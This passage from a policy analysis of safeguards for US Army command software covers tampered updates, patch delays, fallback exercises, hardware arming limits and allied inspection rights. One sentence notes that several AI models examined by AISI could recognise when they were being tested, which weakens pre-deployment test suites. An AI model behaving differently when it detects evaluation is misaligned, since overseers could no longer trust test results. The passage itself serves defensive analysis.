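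That explanation could determine whether the tool is practical. If a release has 5,000 files and the tool wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, analysts would have 50 false alarms. At two weeks each, these would take one analyst about two years. If the tool checked only the 200 files changed since the last approved version, it would raise two false alarms, which would take about a month. These figures are illustrative, since the Army has not published the tool's error rate.

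The same centre built ARGUS, which runs more than 1,000 tests on a language model before the Army uses it and can block harmful prompts and answers. These tests should catch many accidental failures, but they are weaker evidence about a model that can recognise when it is being tested, as several of the models AISI examined could.

### Delays and urgent patches

Waiting to install an update helps protect against tampering but delays security patches, so whether a critical headquarters should wait depends on how common tampered updates are compared with attacks on unpatched flaws.

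Suppose early users have a 5 per cent chance each day of noticing that an update has been tampered with. If a critical headquarters waited 14 days before installing the update, those users would have a 51 per cent chance of noticing in time. But if an attacker had a 1 per cent chance each day of exploiting a known flaw that the headquarters had not patched, that chance would rise to 13 per cent over the same 14 days.

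In an invented example, 1,000 updates include one tampered version and 50 urgent patches. Delaying all of them would, on average, prevent about 0.5 attacks through the tampered version but allow six or seven through unpatched flaws. Delaying every update would then make sense only if a tampered update did at least about 13 times as much harm as an exploited flaw. That is possible for a data layer that serves a whole corps, but unlikely for a logistics application.

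It would be better to delay new features and speed up security patches. But an attacker can label a tampered update "urgent", so the fast route should accept only small changes that fix a named flaw, and a government engineer should compare the new code with the old before signing. That comparison is impossible when a supplier bundles a security fix with hundreds of other changes, so contracts should require suppliers to ship security fixes separately.

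Separate patches mean more versions to test and support, but the Army could limit this extra work to the data layer and to programs that can order weapons to fire.

### Exercises and local copies

The broadest safeguard is a force's ability to keep fighting without the platform. It protects against an accident, an intruder, a hostile AI system or a supplier that withdraws its service, because it doesn't depend on knowing what went wrong.

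US Army units already plan primary, alternate, contingency and emergency ways to communicate. Those plans can fail if all four methods carry data for the same application on the same tablet. A proper exercise would switch off the shared data layer without warning for two or three days and make a division find targets, clear airspace and order ammunition by other means. Another useful exercise would be to leave the software running, remove an enemy column from the map and record how long the staff take to notice.

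The exercises would take up training days and make units look slow. Commanders who have just promised decisions in seconds may not want to publish how long the same decisions take by radio. No published rule appears to require a division to do a full exercise without NGC2. The need for these exercises will grow as units hand in their older equipment.

A headquarters can also keep earlier versions of the software on its own computers. If a new version fails or looks suspicious, staff can go back to an old one without asking the supplier. If tampering went unnoticed for eight months, as it did at SolarWinds, a headquarters that saved one version a month would need at least nine copies to be sure of having a clean one.

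Old versions have security flaws and may be unable to read data saved by newer versions, so staff have to practise restoring the old versions. It is unclear how many headquarters hold older versions of MSS that they have tested.

### Weapon limits that an update cannot change

Weapons can have limits that no remote update can alter. A drone might have an arming switch that only a person can move, or a separate chip that ends the flight after 40 minutes whatever the main program does. Someone would have to open the drone to change these limits. With the switch, an attacker who controlled Lattice could still misdirect a drone that soldiers had armed, but couldn't arm the ones in storage.

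US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires protection against tampering, but it is unclear which of Anduril's weapons have limits built into their hardware. Such limits add weight and cost, and mistakes in them are slow to correct. If a chip kept a drone inside a fixed area and the front moved 50 miles, crews would have to alter every drone by hand. Hardware limits on arming and flight time are therefore more practical than limits on location.

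An early draft of the House bill, from the House Armed Services Committee, would have the Pentagon set standards for a common operating system for small drones. This would make it easier to buy drones from many companies and to replace any one supplier. But if the companies all used the same code, one flaw could affect every drone, so independent safety chips would matter more.

### What allied governments ask for

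Allies have pressed hardest for independence over the F-35. Israel and Britain both wanted to be able to test and change the aircraft they had bought without asking the US government. Israel won much of the independence it wanted, but Britain did not get its own reprogramming laboratory.

Allied buyers of command software have at least as much reason to ask for this, but neither Palantir nor Anduril appears to have granted it in any published contract. Palantir's standard terms in Britain specify who owns the data, but not who may inspect the code, refuse an update or keep the system running after a dispute.

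A small country can't afford a laboratory that rebuilds and tests every release. NATO members that use the same software could share one, and together they would have more bargaining power with the supplier. The United States might object to other governments seeing code that its own forces use. It could still let them test the finished program and hold the second signature on updates to their own installations, so they could refuse a bad update without seeing the source code.
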